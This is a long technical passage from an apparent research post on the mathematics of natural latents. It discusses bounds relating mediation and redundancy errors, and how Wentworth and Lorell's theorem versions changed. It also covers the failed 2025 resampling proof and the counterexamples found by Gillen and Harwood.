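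For latents in general, the worst exact mediator leaves at least as much uncertainty about Alice's latent as the larger of her two redundancy errors, since Bob can choose either observable as his mediator. It leaves at most the sum of the two errors. Alice can therefore determine the worst case to within a factor of two by measuring both errors, and exactly if one of them is zero.

### When two natural latents agree better than the bound

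The median and the bias illustrate only one direction of the theorem. There is no useful bound in the other direction, because the median takes only two values and cannot determine the bias, which is a real number. The medians of Carol's first and second batches are two latents of the same kind. They agree about 98% of the time, and each leaves about 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the other. But a median is a poor mediator, with an error of 2.94 bits, so even the separate bound is about 3.0 bits, which is vacuous for a variable with 1 bit of entropy. By the gap formula, the bound exceeds the actual uncertainty by about 2.87 bits, all of which is dependence between the batches that neither median explains.

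A finer summary does better. Suppose Carol divides the possible shares of heads into ten equal bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and records the band for each batch. The band has about 3.32 bits of entropy. It explains much more of the dependence between the batches than the median does, so its mediation error falls to about 1.0 bit. Its redundancy error is zero given its own batch and about 0.44 bits given the other, because the two batches' shares can now fall on opposite sides of any of nine boundaries. The separate bound is about 1.4 bits, well below 3.32. The two bands match about 86% of the time, and the actual uncertainty about either band given the other is 0.68 bits.

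| Latent to be recovered | Latent already known | Entropy of the first | Published bound | Errors added separately | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species judged by height | Species judged by colour | 1 | 0.16 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Median of first batch | Bias of the coin | 1 | 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Median of first batch | Median of second batch | 1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| Band of first batch | Band of second batch | 3.32 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.68 |

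(All values are in bits. The plants are those from the field in which 1% have the height of one species and the colour of the other.)

In the plant example, adding the errors separately gives the exact answer. The published form of the bound is twice as large and becomes vacuous once more than about 11% of the plants are mixed. But none of these examples has all three errors at full strength, so a better proof might still reduce the constants.

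### Why no better constants are possible

A small construction rules that out. Let A, B and C be independent variables, each with an entropy of ε, and let

X1 = (A, C), X2 = (B, C), Λ = a constant, Λ' = (A, B, C)

The constant is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2) = H(C) = ε. The other latent mediates perfectly, since it contains everything. Given X1, only B is unknown, and given X2, only A is unknown, so both its redundancy errors are ε. Both latents are natural to within ε, and the constant determines nothing about Λ':

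H(Λ'|Λ) = H(A) + H(B) + H(C) = 3ε

This equals ε_med + 2ε_red, with no slack at all.

Λ' has only 3ε bits of entropy here, so the bound is vacuous and the example may prove little about latents that anyone would care about. Adding a large variable that both observables reveal fixes this. For example, a factory makes four models of machine in equal numbers, and two inspectors each write a report on every machine. Both reports name the model. Three independent defects each affect 1.3% of machines, so each defect has an entropy of 0.1 bits. Only the first inspector can detect defect A, only the second can detect defect B, and both can detect defect C.

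Bob's latent is the model alone. It omits the one defect that appears in both reports, so its mediation error is 0.1 bits. Alice's latent is the model together with all three defects. Each report leaves out one defect, so each of her redundancy errors is 0.1 bits. Her latent has 2.3 bits of entropy, and 0.3 bits of that remain unknown given Bob's latent, exactly the amount the bound allows.

Changing how common the defects are changes the three errors independently, and the amount left unknown always equals their sum. The bound is therefore exact for any combination of error sizes, so no formula based on the three errors alone, linear or not, can give a tighter one.

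The bound can also be exact in both directions at once. Suppose the machines have six such defects, two that only the first inspector can detect, two that only the second can detect and two that both can. Alice records the model and one defect of each kind, and Bob records the model and the other three. Each latent misses one defect that is in both reports and, for each report, contains one defect missing from that report, so all six errors are 0.1 bits. Each latent leaves 0.3 bits of the other unknown. Tighter bounds are still possible with more information about the distribution than these errors, but given the errors alone, the theorem's only slack comes from using a single ε_red in its published form.

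### The bound for noisy latents

For latents that may contain irrelevant noise, the corresponding theorem limits a different quantity. Write X for the pair (X1, X2). If Λ mediates and Λ' satisfies the stochastic redundancy conditions, then

I(Λ';X|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ';X1|X2)

provided that Λ and Λ' are independent given X. With every error at most ε, the right-hand side is again at most 3ε. The left-hand side is the information about the observables that Λ' contains and Λ lacks.

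The derivation resembles the earlier one. The chain rule splits the left-hand side into I(Λ';X1|Λ) and I(Λ';X2|X1,Λ). As before, I(Λ';X1|Λ) is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ). That leaves two terms that differ from the redundancy errors only because Λ appears in the condition. For one of them,

I(Λ';X2|X1,Λ) ≤ I(Λ';X2,Λ|X1) = I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ;Λ'|X)

and I(Λ;Λ'|X) is zero by assumption. The same step with X1 and X2 exchanged deals with the other. If the latents are only approximately independent given X, the bound grows by at most 2·I(Λ;Λ'|X).

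In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell give a looser bound, which is twice the sum of the mediation error, the redundancy error and the error in the independence assumption. The derivation above uses the mediation error only once. For Carol's median, the March bound is about 0.12 bits and the one derived above is 0.058, because the derivation counts each redundancy error only once. The constant of 3 cannot be improved here either, since the factory example meets the independence assumption and its stochastic errors equal its deterministic ones.

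The bound can fail without the independence assumption. Let X1 and X2 be independent tosses of a fair coin, and let Bob's latent be the toss of a third coin. It mediates perfectly because X1 and X2 are already independent. Alice's latent records whether Bob's coin matches X1. On its own it is independent of both observables, so its stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But the two latents together determine X1, so I(Λ';X|Λ) is 1 bit although all three error terms are zero. The example violates the assumption because the latents are dependent even given the observables.

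Alice can always make her latent independent of Bob's given X. Wentworth and Lorell have her replace it with a new draw from its distribution given X, using new random bits. Her errors don't change, because the replacement has the same joint distribution with the observables. In the coin example, her new latent is an unrelated toss. Resampling is unnecessary when a latent is a function of X, and nearly so when X almost determines it, because I(Λ;Λ'|X) is at most H(Λ'|X). This is why the deterministic theorem has no independence condition.

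The stochastic theorem allows the coin's bias as a redundant latent, but the deterministic one does not, because the bias has infinite entropy given any number of flips. Each batch adds about 0.50 bits to what the other reveals about the bias. If Bob chooses an exact mediator that is related to the bias only through the flips, then by the theorem it lacks at most 1.0 of the 4.88 bits that the two batches together give about the bias. If he chooses a whole batch as his latent, it lacks 0.50 bits.

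Such latents may also be easier to find in practice. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching datasets for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two. These are the three stochastic conditions, with one variable serving as the latent.

The price is that the guarantee covers only shared information about X. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's splits into two parts:

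H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X)

The stochastic theorem limits the first term but not the second, which is the noise. If Alice's latent includes an unrelated die roll, Bob's may contain everything hers does about the observables and still leave 2.58 bits of uncertainty about hers. If she can measure the noise, she can add it to the bound. Under the independence assumption, the noise equals H(Λ'|X) and has to be added only once. It appears twice in the deterministic bound because it is part of both H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2).

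## Earlier versions of the theorem and growth with the number of observables

Wentworth and Lorell arrived at the bound ε_med + 2ε_red after publishing weaker ones. They first proved the theorem in November 2023, in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, and published a separate post on it that December. The error bound in both posts grows in proportion to the number of observables, n. This growth disappeared in June 2024, returned in the March 2025 paper and disappeared again in September 2025, each time because the redundancy condition changed.

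X denotes all the observables together, and Ri denotes all of them except Xi. Some versions use two errors besides ε_med and ε_red. The error ε_ind is I(Λ;Λ'|X), the dependence between the two latents given X, and ε_noise is H(Λ'|X), the uncertainty about the redundant latent given X.

| Version | Redundancy condition on Λ' | What the bound limits | Two observables | n observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
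| December 2023 post | All-but-one, stochastic | Information about X that Λ' has and Λ lacks | 2(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind) | n(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind) |
| June 2024 addendum | Stochastic, over two groups of observables | Entropy of Λ' given Λ | 2(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind) + ε_noise | Same, with two groups |
| July 2024 post | Deterministic, over two groups of observables | Entropy of Λ' given Λ | ε_med + 2ε_red | Same, with two groups |
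| March 2025 paper | All-but-one, stochastic | Information about X that Λ' has and Λ lacks | 2(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind) | n(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind) |
| September 2025 paper | Any-one, deterministic | Entropy of Λ' given Λ | ε_med + 2ε_red | Same |

(In the stochastic rows, ε_red is a conditional mutual information, and in the deterministic rows it is a conditional entropy. The addendum's row gives the bound that its argument implies when the chain rule supplies the last step.)

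### What changed between versions

The 2023 theorem assumes that leaving out any one observable loses almost no information about Λ'. If the latents are also independent given X, then Λ contains nearly all the information that Λ' does about the observables. The post also allows another variable, representing the rest of the world (such as the gas between two distant chunks), as long as it adds no information about Λ' beyond what the observables give.

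This conclusion still permits irrelevant noise, such as an appended die roll. The June 2024 addendum limits the noise by also assuming that X nearly determines the latents. The whole of H(Λ'|Λ) is then at most the old bound plus ε_noise. The addendum also divides the observables into two groups instead of leaving them out one at a time, as the December post did, so its bound does not depend on n.

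The deterministic version came a month later, in July, and assumes that each group nearly determines Λ'. Its proof can therefore attach copies of Λ' to the two groups instead of splicing diagrams, so it uses the mediation error only once and doesn't need the independence condition. For deterministic latents with all their errors at most ε, the deterministic version gives a bound of 3ε. The addendum's bound can be as large as 5ε, because ε_ind may be as large as the noise, which then counts three times.

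In March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell returned to the 2023 conditions. The paper proves both the theorem and its converse, that all-but-one redundancy is necessary if Alice wants her latent to be expressible in terms of any mediator Bob might choose. With n observables, any n − 1 of them form a mediator, because only one variable is left and it has nothing else to depend on. Bob could therefore use any of these sets, Ri, as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be expressible in terms of each one. The guarantee applies to a resampled copy of Alice's latent, so that the independence condition holds.

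The September paper keeps the title and most of the examples but has a different theorem. In the March version of the bicycle example, the colour of the bicycle is redundant because someone can still tell what it is when any one pixel of the photograph is hidden, whereas in the September version it is redundant because any one small patch is enough to reveal it. The later condition requires far more of each observable, but the bound no longer depends on n.

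### Where the factor of n comes from

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* works through the 2023 proof as its closing example. In Bob's mediation diagram, each observable has a single arrow, which comes from Λ. In Alice's redundancy diagram for Xi, her latent Λ' depends on Xi only through the other observables, Ri. Stitching these diagrams together gives a diagram over all the variables with an error of at most ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind.

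The next step adds an arrow between the two latents and reorders the variables so that Λ' comes first, then Λ, then the observables. This reordering is valid because no arrows enter the group from outside. In the resulting diagram, Xi depends on Λ alone, but every other observable may depend on both latents and on the other observables.

So each diagram establishes for only one observable that it depends on Λ alone. To cover all of them, the proof builds n such diagrams and splices them, taking the parents of X1 from the first, the parents of X2 from the second, and so on. The splicing rule adds the errors of all the diagrams, giving n(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind). In the spliced diagram every observable depends on Λ alone, and merging the observables into a single node gives the conclusion, Λ' → Λ → X.

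The splicing rule often overcounts, as Carol's three flips showed, so the factor of n might come only from overcounting. A derivation from entropies shows how much of the factor is unnecessary.

### The same growth from the chain rule

The derivation uses the dual total correlation of the observables given Λ:

D = H(X|Λ) − Σi H(Xi|Ri,Λ)

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one observable that remains when Λ and all the other observables are known. D is the joint uncertainty H(X|Λ) minus these terms. It is never negative because, by the chain rule, H(X|Λ) is a sum in which each Xi is conditioned only on Λ and the observables before it, and conditioning on the rest as well cannot increase any term.

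The information about X that Λ' has and Λ lacks is

I(Λ';X|Λ) = H(X|Λ) − H(X|Λ,Λ')

By definition, the first term on the right equals D + Σi H(Xi|Ri,Λ). The second is at least Σi H(Xi|Ri,Λ,Λ'), since the dual total correlation is also non-negative when we condition on both latents. Subtracting gives

I(Λ';X|Λ) ≤ D + Σi I(Λ';Xi|Ri,Λ)

Now add H(Λ'|X,Λ) to both sides. The left-hand side becomes H(Λ'|Λ). Each term in the sum on the right is H(Λ'|Ri,Λ) − H(Λ'|X,Λ), so

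H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ D + Σi H(Λ'|Ri,Λ) − (n−1)·H(Λ'|X,Λ) ≤ D + Σi H(Λ'|Ri)

The terms H(Λ'|Ri) are the all-but-one redundancy errors in their deterministic form. There are n of them, and each enters once.

It remains to limit D by the mediation error, the total correlation T = Σi H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ). Adding the definitions of D and T cancels the joint entropy:

D + T = Σi (H(Xi|Λ) − H(Xi|Ri,Λ)) = Σi I(Xi;Ri|Λ)

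For any i, T equals I(Xi;Ri|Λ) plus the total correlation among the observables in Ri. The second part is never negative, so each I(Xi;Ri|Λ) is at most T. The sum of n such terms is at most nT, and therefore D ≤ (n−1)T. The bound for deterministic latents under all-but-one redundancy is

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ (n−1)ε_med + nε_red

With n = 2, this is the two-observable bound again.

For noisy latents, we can stop at the inequality for I(Λ';X|Λ) and remove Λ from the conditions in its last sum, which adds at most ε_ind for each observable. This gives (n−1)ε_med + n(ε_red + ε_ind), which is smaller than the published bound by ε_med. The extra ε_med in the published bound comes from the last step of the diagram proof. In the spliced diagram, the observables are also independent of each other given Λ, so its error is T + I(Λ';X|Λ), and merging the observables into one node discards T. Keeping track of T in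 that step would give the sharper bound without using entropies.

### Examples that reach the bound

To see the growth in the mediation term, suppose that n displays are normally all blank, but with probability δ they show one random bit each, constrained so that the number of ones is even. Let Bob's latent Λ record only whether the displays are blank, and let Alice's latent Λ' be the contents of all the displays.

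Any single display determines Bob's latent. When the displays are blank, their total correlation is zero. When they are not, each display has 1 bit of entropy, but the n displays together have only n − 1 bits because the last bit follows from the others. Their total correlation is then 1 bit, so Bob's mediation error is δ.

Alice's latent mediates perfectly, since it contains everything. Anyone who sees all the displays but one can work out the missing bit from the parity rule, so all n of her redundancy errors are zero. Both latents are natural under the all-but-one condition, with no error above δ. But when the displays are not blank, Bob's latent says nothing about which bits they show, and so

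H(Λ'|Λ) = (n−1)δ

With 1,000 displays and δ = 1%, every error is at most 0.01 bits. Alice's latent has 10.07 bits of entropy, of which 9.99 remain when Bob's latent is known.

In the example, the other n − 1 displays jointly determine the first display's bit, but any smaller group of them reveals nothing about it except that the displays are not blank. No second display carries a copy of the bit. This contradicts a natural reading of all-but-one redundancy, which the March paper explains by saying that at least two observables must carry any information about Λ'.

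One reader of the December 2023 post suspected that adding the arrow between the latents was the most wasteful step in the proof, apart from the final merging of the observables. Adding the arrow can be wasteful in general, but it isn't for the displays. The proof gives a bound of nδ, and the only waste is the δ discarded in the final merging.

Bob could still guess Alice's latent correctly 99% of the time by always guessing that the displays are blank. The entropy is large only because a rare event has an enormous number of possible outcomes. But the redundancy term can grow in a way that produces frequent disagreement. In a version of the earlier factory example with 1,000 inspectors, every report names the model of the machine, and each inspector can also detect one defect that nobody else can. Each defect affects 0.1% of machines, independently of the others. Bob records the model, and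 Alice records the model and all 1,000 defects.

Bob's latent is an exact natural latent. Alice's mediates exactly, and leaving out one report loses only the 0.0114 bits of entropy in that inspector's defect. But Bob's latent leaves 11.4 bits of hers unknown. His best guess is that a machine has none of the defects he doesn't record, and this is wrong for about 63% of machines.

If we combine the two examples so that each report contains a private defect and one of the parity bits, both terms reach their limits at once. Bob's latent then leaves exactly (n−1)ε_med + nε_red of Alice's latent undetermined. A bound that uses only these errors must therefore depend on n unless the all-but-one condition or the observables change.

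### Requiring every observable to reveal the latent

The September paper instead requires that each observable alone nearly determines Λ'. We can then pick any two observables, Xi and Xj, and ignore the others. Given Λ, the dependence between these two is at most the total correlation of all n, so the two-observable theorem applies and gives the bound ε_med + 2ε_red for any n. More observables can help, because Alice can choose the pair with the smallest errors.

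The September paper still contains a passage that fits the old condition. In it, Wentworth and Lorell describe a die rolled 1,000 times, where any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of its bias, and warn that the bound grows with n. The bound did grow with n in the March theorem, but the September theorem requires each single roll to reveal the latent, and its bound has no factor of n.

Single coin flips cannot meet the new condition, though patches of a photograph and chunks of a gas can. For example, Alice's latent could be whether at least half of 1,000 flips were heads. A guess based on one flip is right only three times out of four, which leaves 0.81 bits of the latent unknown. The bound is then about 1.6 bits, which is more than the latent's entropy of 1 bit.

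The condition is also stronger than Alice's guarantee requires when there are three or more observables. A single observable is not generally a mediator in that case, since X2 and X3 can still depend on each other given X1. Bob therefore can't always choose X1 as his latent, so Alice's latent doesn't have to be a function of it. For example, let the observables be two fair coin tosses and a record of whether they match, and let Alice's latent be all three. Any exact mediator must determine all three variables, because each is a function of the other two but must also be independent of them given the mediator, which is possible only if it has a single possible value. Alice's guarantee is therefore perfect, and the all-but-one bound correctly gives zero. But each observable alone leaves 1 bit of her latent unknown, so the any-one bound is 2 bits, which is vacuous. This is why the converse in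 the September paper concerns a pair of observables, whereas the March converse holds for any number.

### Grouping the observables into chunks

The other remedy keeps the redundancy condition and changes what counts as an observable. In both papers, Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls of the die as one observable and the second 500 as another. This leaves two observables, so the factor of n becomes a factor of 2.

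Chunking never raises the mediation error because, given Λ, the dependence between two groups is the total correlation of all the observables minus the total correlation within each group. The redundancy errors can rise but not fall, since leaving out 500 rolls loses at least as much information as leaving out one of them. Whether chunking helps overall depends on the latent.

Grouping the flips into two halves greatly improves the bound for the majority outcome of 1,000 flips. Without grouping, leaving out one flip matters only if the other 999 contain exactly 499 heads. Under a uniform prior on the bias, this has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the majority then has 1 bit of entropy. Each redundancy error is therefore 0.001 bits, and the 1,000 errors add up to a bound of 1 bit. The same calculation gives 1 bit for any even number of flips, so collecting more data never makes the bound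 useful. With two halves, a normal approximation like the one for Carol's median gives a redundancy error of 0.041 bits for each half and a bound of 0.082 bits, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Knowing the true bias leaves 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

Chunking makes the bound slightly worse when the latent is the bias itself, as a stochastic latent. Leaving out one flip loses about 0.00072 bits of information about the bias, so 1,000 of these errors add up to 0.72 bits. Leaving out half the flips loses 0.50 bits, so the two halves give a bound of 1.0 bits.

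| Number of equal groups | Bound for the majority outcome | Bound for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.082 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 (single flips) | 1.0 | 0.72 |

(All values are in bits, for 1,000 flips and a Bob whose latent mediates exactly.)

The pattern for the bias holds whenever the flips are independent given Alice's latent. Each extra flip then adds less information about the latent than the one before, so the loss from leaving out a group is at least the sum of the losses from leaving out each member alone. Chunking therefore cannot lower the total loss.

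The same holds for the papers' own example, a six-sided die. A die has five free probabilities and a coin has one, so the figures are roughly five times larger, at about 3.6 bits for single rolls and 5 bits for halves. The error for each roll shrinks as 1/n, which cancels the single-roll bound's scaling with n, so halves don't give the much better bound that Wentworth and Lorell expect for the die's bias. Their advice to use halves is right for a latent like the majority outcome, whose error for each group falls much more slowly than the number of groups grows.

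Some latents contain too much detail for chunking to give a useful bound. Suppose Alice records the exact number of heads in 1,000 flips. That number and any 999 of the flips determine the remaining flip, which has about 0.72 bits of entropy given the 999 flips alone. This is the redundancy error for every flip, so the bound is over 700 bits for a variable with about 10 bits of entropy. Splitting the flips into halves reduces the bound to about 11 bits, which is still vacuous.

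Chunking requires that the latent can be recovered from either group alone. The two agents must also be able to agree on the groups, since the theorem concerns latents over the same observables. The condition on Bob's latent is weaker, however, because it has to explain only the dependence between the groups, not the dependence within them. If Bob's latent mediates among all the single flips, it also mediates between the halves, so Alice can compute the bound for several groupings and use the smallest.

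Splitting the even-parity displays into two halves does not change what Alice can be sure of. When the displays are not blank, one half leaves n/2 − 1 bits of the other unknown, so each redundancy error rises from zero to (n/2 − 1)δ. The mediation error between the halves is still δ. The two-observable bound is therefore δ + 2(n/2 − 1)δ = (n−1)δ, which is exactly how much the latents differ.

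## The 2025 resampling bound of nine times the error, and why it failed

The uniqueness theorem for deterministic natural latents covers all the information in a latent, while the one for stochastic natural latents covers only the latent's information about the observables. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the stronger, deterministic theorem loses almost no generality. They conjectured that if two observables have a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε, the same observables also have a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most a small multiple of ε. They would have accepted a factor of two or three. The bound had to hold for both large and small errors, and it had to fall to zero with ε.

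The conjecture is true when the errors are exactly zero, since the block label is then a deterministic latent. When a latent is only approximate, there may be no blocks, and there is no obvious guarantee that some level of rounding keeps both errors small, for the bias of Carol's coin or for other latents.

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with a factor of nine and closed the bounty. They cited the result in their September paper on deterministic latents as background to their move away from stochastic ones. In October, two readers found that the first half of the proof was wrong. The theorem in the September paper doesn't depend on the proof, but the assurance that deterministic latents are general enough did.

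### Resampling a latent

The proof begins by replacing the latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given one observable. Writing Λ* for the new latent and choosing X2 as the observable, we get

P[X1, X2, Λ*=λ] = P[X1,X2] · P[Λ=λ|X2]

For Carol's coin, Λ* is a guess at the bias, drawn at random from what the second batch alone suggests about it.

Wentworth and Lorell had already used resampling to isolate redundant information. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* illustrates this with a collection of genomes. We throw one genome away and draw a replacement from a distribution based on all the others. If the others all begin with the same sequence, the replacement will too, but a mutation found in 10% of them will appear in the replacement only about 10% of the time. After many replacements, only highly redundant information remains.

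They had also used resampling to compute a natural latent from the data without knowing one in advance. The method redraws every observable at once, each from its distribution given all the others, and uses the redrawn set as the latent. If any latent over the data satisfies mediation and any-one redundancy with small errors, the redrawn set does too, with factors of 9 and 7 on the two kinds of error. The proof requires at least three observables. In a test on normally distributed data, the latent that generated the data had a redundancy error of 2.139 bits. The redrawn set had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. The factors imply that no latent over those data can have both errors below about 0.13 bits.

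With two observables, the August argument needed a different guarantee. The original latent has two redundancy errors, r1 = I(Λ;X2|X1) and r2 = I(Λ;X1|X2). The resampled latent Λ* depends on X2 alone, so I(Λ*;X1|X2) is zero. The open question is how large I(Λ*;X2|X1) can be. For Carol's coin, a normal approximation gives 0.79 bits, up from r1 = 0.50 bits. The original bias has no mediation error and the resampled bias has 0.29 bits, so the total of all three errors rises only slightly, from 1.00 to 1.08 bits.

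### Nine times the error in three steps

Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) claims that if r1 and r2 are both at most ε, then I(Λ*;X2|X1) is at most 9ε. The claim assumes that every combination of values has nonzero probability, but it doesn't require Λ to mediate.

The first step shows that it would be enough to prove the bound for very small errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p and otherwise be blank. A blank is equally likely whatever the observables are, so it contributes nothing to the redundancy errors. When Γ equals Λ, p multiplies both probabilities inside each logarithm and cancels, but it remains outside as a weight. Both redundancy errors of Γ are therefore exactly p times those of Λ, and the same is true after resampling. So if a latent with large errors broke the bound, mixing in enough blanks would give a latent with arbitrarily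 small errors that broke the bound by the same factor.

The second step replaces KL divergence with something that behaves like distance. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

H²(P,Q) = Σ (√P − √Q)²

which is the squared straight-line distance between the vectors of square roots. When P and Q are close in the right sense, a Taylor expansion gives D(P‖Q) ≈ 2H²(P,Q), with the divergence in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). KL divergence has no triangle inequality, but straight-line distance does, so we can limit the distance between two distributions by going through others.

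The third step finds a route from the distribution of the resampled latent given both observables to its distribution given X1 alone:

P[Λ|X2] → P[Λ|X1,X2] → P[Λ|X1] → P[Λ*|X1]

The redundancy conditions bound the first two legs. For the last leg, P[Λ|X1] is the average of P[Λ|X1,X2] over X2 given X1, and P[Λ*|X1] is the same average of P[Λ|X2]. Averaging both ends of a leg can't make it longer, so the last leg is no longer than the first. If we scale distances so that each leg is at most √ε, the whole route is at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

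Keeping the two errors separate gives a bound of (2√r2 + √r1)², which is at most 5(r1 + r2) and is closest to that limit when r2 is about four times r1. Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for bad cases. The worst resampled error was about four times the sum of the two original errors, or 8ε if both equal ε. But in those cases one error was five to ten times the other, so they expected that a better proof could reduce the factor to about 4 by going directly from P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ|X2]. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the worst ratio was about 1.

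### Merging the latent's values

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* tries to remove the noise from the resampled latent. It first extends the ninefold bound to the mediation error. The three stochastic conditions treat X1, X2 and Λ alike, since each requires two of them to be nearly independent given the third. Redrawing Λ from X2 produces the distribution P[X2]·P[X1|X2]·P[Λ|X2], and so does redrawing X1 from X2. We can therefore apply the resampling claim with X1 in the role of the latent, which limits the new mediation error to 9ε. The resampled latent's errors are then at most 0, 9ε and 9ε.

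The proof next looks for a Pareto-optimal latent, one for which no error can fall unless another rises, that does at least as well as Λ* on all three. It minimises a weighted sum of the errors by setting the derivative to zero. Suppose two values of the latent, λ and λ', are both possible for the same x2. Subtracting the condition for one from the condition for the other gives

a · log(P[x1|λ] / P[x1|λ']) = b · log(P[x2|λ] / P[x2|λ'])

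where a and b come from the weights. The left side depends only on x1 and the right side only on x2, so both must be constant. The probabilities of X1 add up to 1 under either value, so λ and λ' predict the same distribution of X1, and merging them makes no error worse.

After all such mergers, each value of X2 is compatible with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2. H(Λ|X1) therefore equals I(Λ;X2|X1), which is at most 9ε, and the result is a deterministic natural latent.

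This half of the argument also has a gap. Let X1 and X2 be fair coins that agree 89% of the time, so they share 0.5 bits and each leaves 0.5 bits of the other unknown. Let the latent equal X2 half the time, at random, and be blank otherwise. It depends only on X2, so one redundancy error is zero, and the other two errors are 0.25 bits each. By the argument above, some function of X2 should do at least as well on all three errors. But X2 has only two values, so the function must be either a copy of X2, which has a redundancy error of 0.5 bits, or a constant, which has a mediation error of 0.5 bits. Adding a little noise to the latent makes every combination of values possible, as the proof assumes, and barely changes these errors.

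The problem arises because one error is exactly zero and can't fall any further. A latent may therefore be Pareto-optimal only because every change that would improve the other errors would raise this one. In that case, all the weight in the weighted sum may have to go on the zero error, which makes a and b both zero and the equation trivial. The proof would therefore have been incomplete even with a correct resampling bound.

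### Why the expansion fails

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty as a project with the research group Dovetail, but Wentworth and Lorell closed it just before the project started. Gillen and Harwood say they worked through the published proof instead, hoping to improve its constant, and after about 20 hours found a fatal error in the resampling step.

Their comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* explains the error with a binary variable. Let its value be 0 with probability zp under P and zq under Q. As z shrinks, the difference between √(zp) and √(zq) goes to zero. The Taylor expansion, however, needs that difference to be small compared with √(zp) itself, and the ratio between them is

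(√p − √q) / √p

which doesn't contain z. The probabilities shrink as fast as their differences, so the higher-order terms never become negligible beside the second-order one.

An early reply objected that the third-order term does go to zero, because the whole expansion is multiplied by the probability. This is correct, but the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate. Mixing in blanks multiplies the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance by the same factor p, so it can't bring their ratio closer to 2. In the binary example with small z, the ratio is about 4.5 if p is 100 times q, and about 12.8 if p is a million times q. Wentworth and Lorell checked the code and the algebra and agreed that the step was invalid.

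KL divergence in nats is never less than the squared Hellinger distance, so small redundancy errors make the first two legs short. The three-leg route therefore proves that the resampled latent's redundancy error is at most 9ε when we measure that error by squared Hellinger distance and ε in nats. Only the conversion back to KL divergence fails, because the divergence can be much larger even when the Hellinger distance is small.

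### Counterexamples, with and without mediation

Besides the fault in the proof, Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample to the bound itself, a distribution for which the resampled error was more than ten times the larger of the two redundancy errors. Almost all of its probability lay on one outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and attributed them to numerical error. One of the two readers had also blamed numerical error, and spent a full day looking for a bug before they confirmed the result with arbitrary-precision software.

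Lorell then strengthened the example. In a limiting case, the ratio of the resampled error to the sum of the two redundancy errors is 5(r+1)/11, where r is a parameter of the distribution. Since r can be as large as we like, no constant would make the theorem as stated true. Lorell tried r = 20 million, which gives a ratio of about nine million.

Both of these calculations leave out the mediation error. That matters because the conjecture concerns latents that also mediate, and the August search had found a ratio of only about 1 when it counted all three errors. In another of Gillen and Harwood's examples, which includes mediation, the resampled error is 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum. In the same exchange they posted a further example in which the ratio goes to infinity.

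A latent can mediate perfectly and still violate any such bound. Suppose a building has two smoke alarms. With probability w both go off, with probability w only the second goes off, and otherwise both stay silent. Let the latent be the state of the first alarm, X1. It mediates exactly, and X1 determines it. Given the state of the second alarm, X2, the latent is uncertain only when that alarm goes off, which happens with probability 2w and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The three errors therefore add up to 2w bits.

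If we redraw the latent from the second alarm, it becomes a fair coin toss whenever that alarm goes off. With probability w/2, the second alarm goes off, the first stays silent, and the new latent nevertheless has the value "went off". Someone who sees both alarms gave that value a probability of one half. Someone who sees only the silent first alarm gave it a probability of about w/2. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities grows without limit as w shrinks, and the redundancy error after resampling is about

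(w/2) · (log2(1/w) + 0.44)

| Probability w | All three errors before | Redundancy error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.035 | 1.8 |
| One in a million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 75 |

(Errors are in bits. Giving the missing combinations a minute probability satisfies the theorem's assumption that all are possible without changing the figures.)

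The ratio passes nine only when w falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so a search over ordinary-looking distributions would find nothing wrong.

In this building, redrawing the latent from the first alarm would add no error. But choosing the better observable does not save the bound in general. If a building has two independent pairs of alarms, with the roles of first and second exchanged in one of them, the ratio is about half as large for either choice and still has no upper limit.

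### Imposing two factorizations in a row

While checking the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. They considered changing the error measure to average out the latent and compare only predictions about the observables. This fails for redundancy because the factorized distribution P[X1,X2]·P[Λ|X1] gives the correct probabilities for the observables whatever the latent is, so every latent would have a redundancy error of zero.

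They had more success with a different question about KL divergence. Define

Q1 = P[X1,X2] · P[Λ|X1]
Q2 = P[X1,X2] · P[Λ|X2]
R = P[X1,X2] · Q2[Λ|X1]

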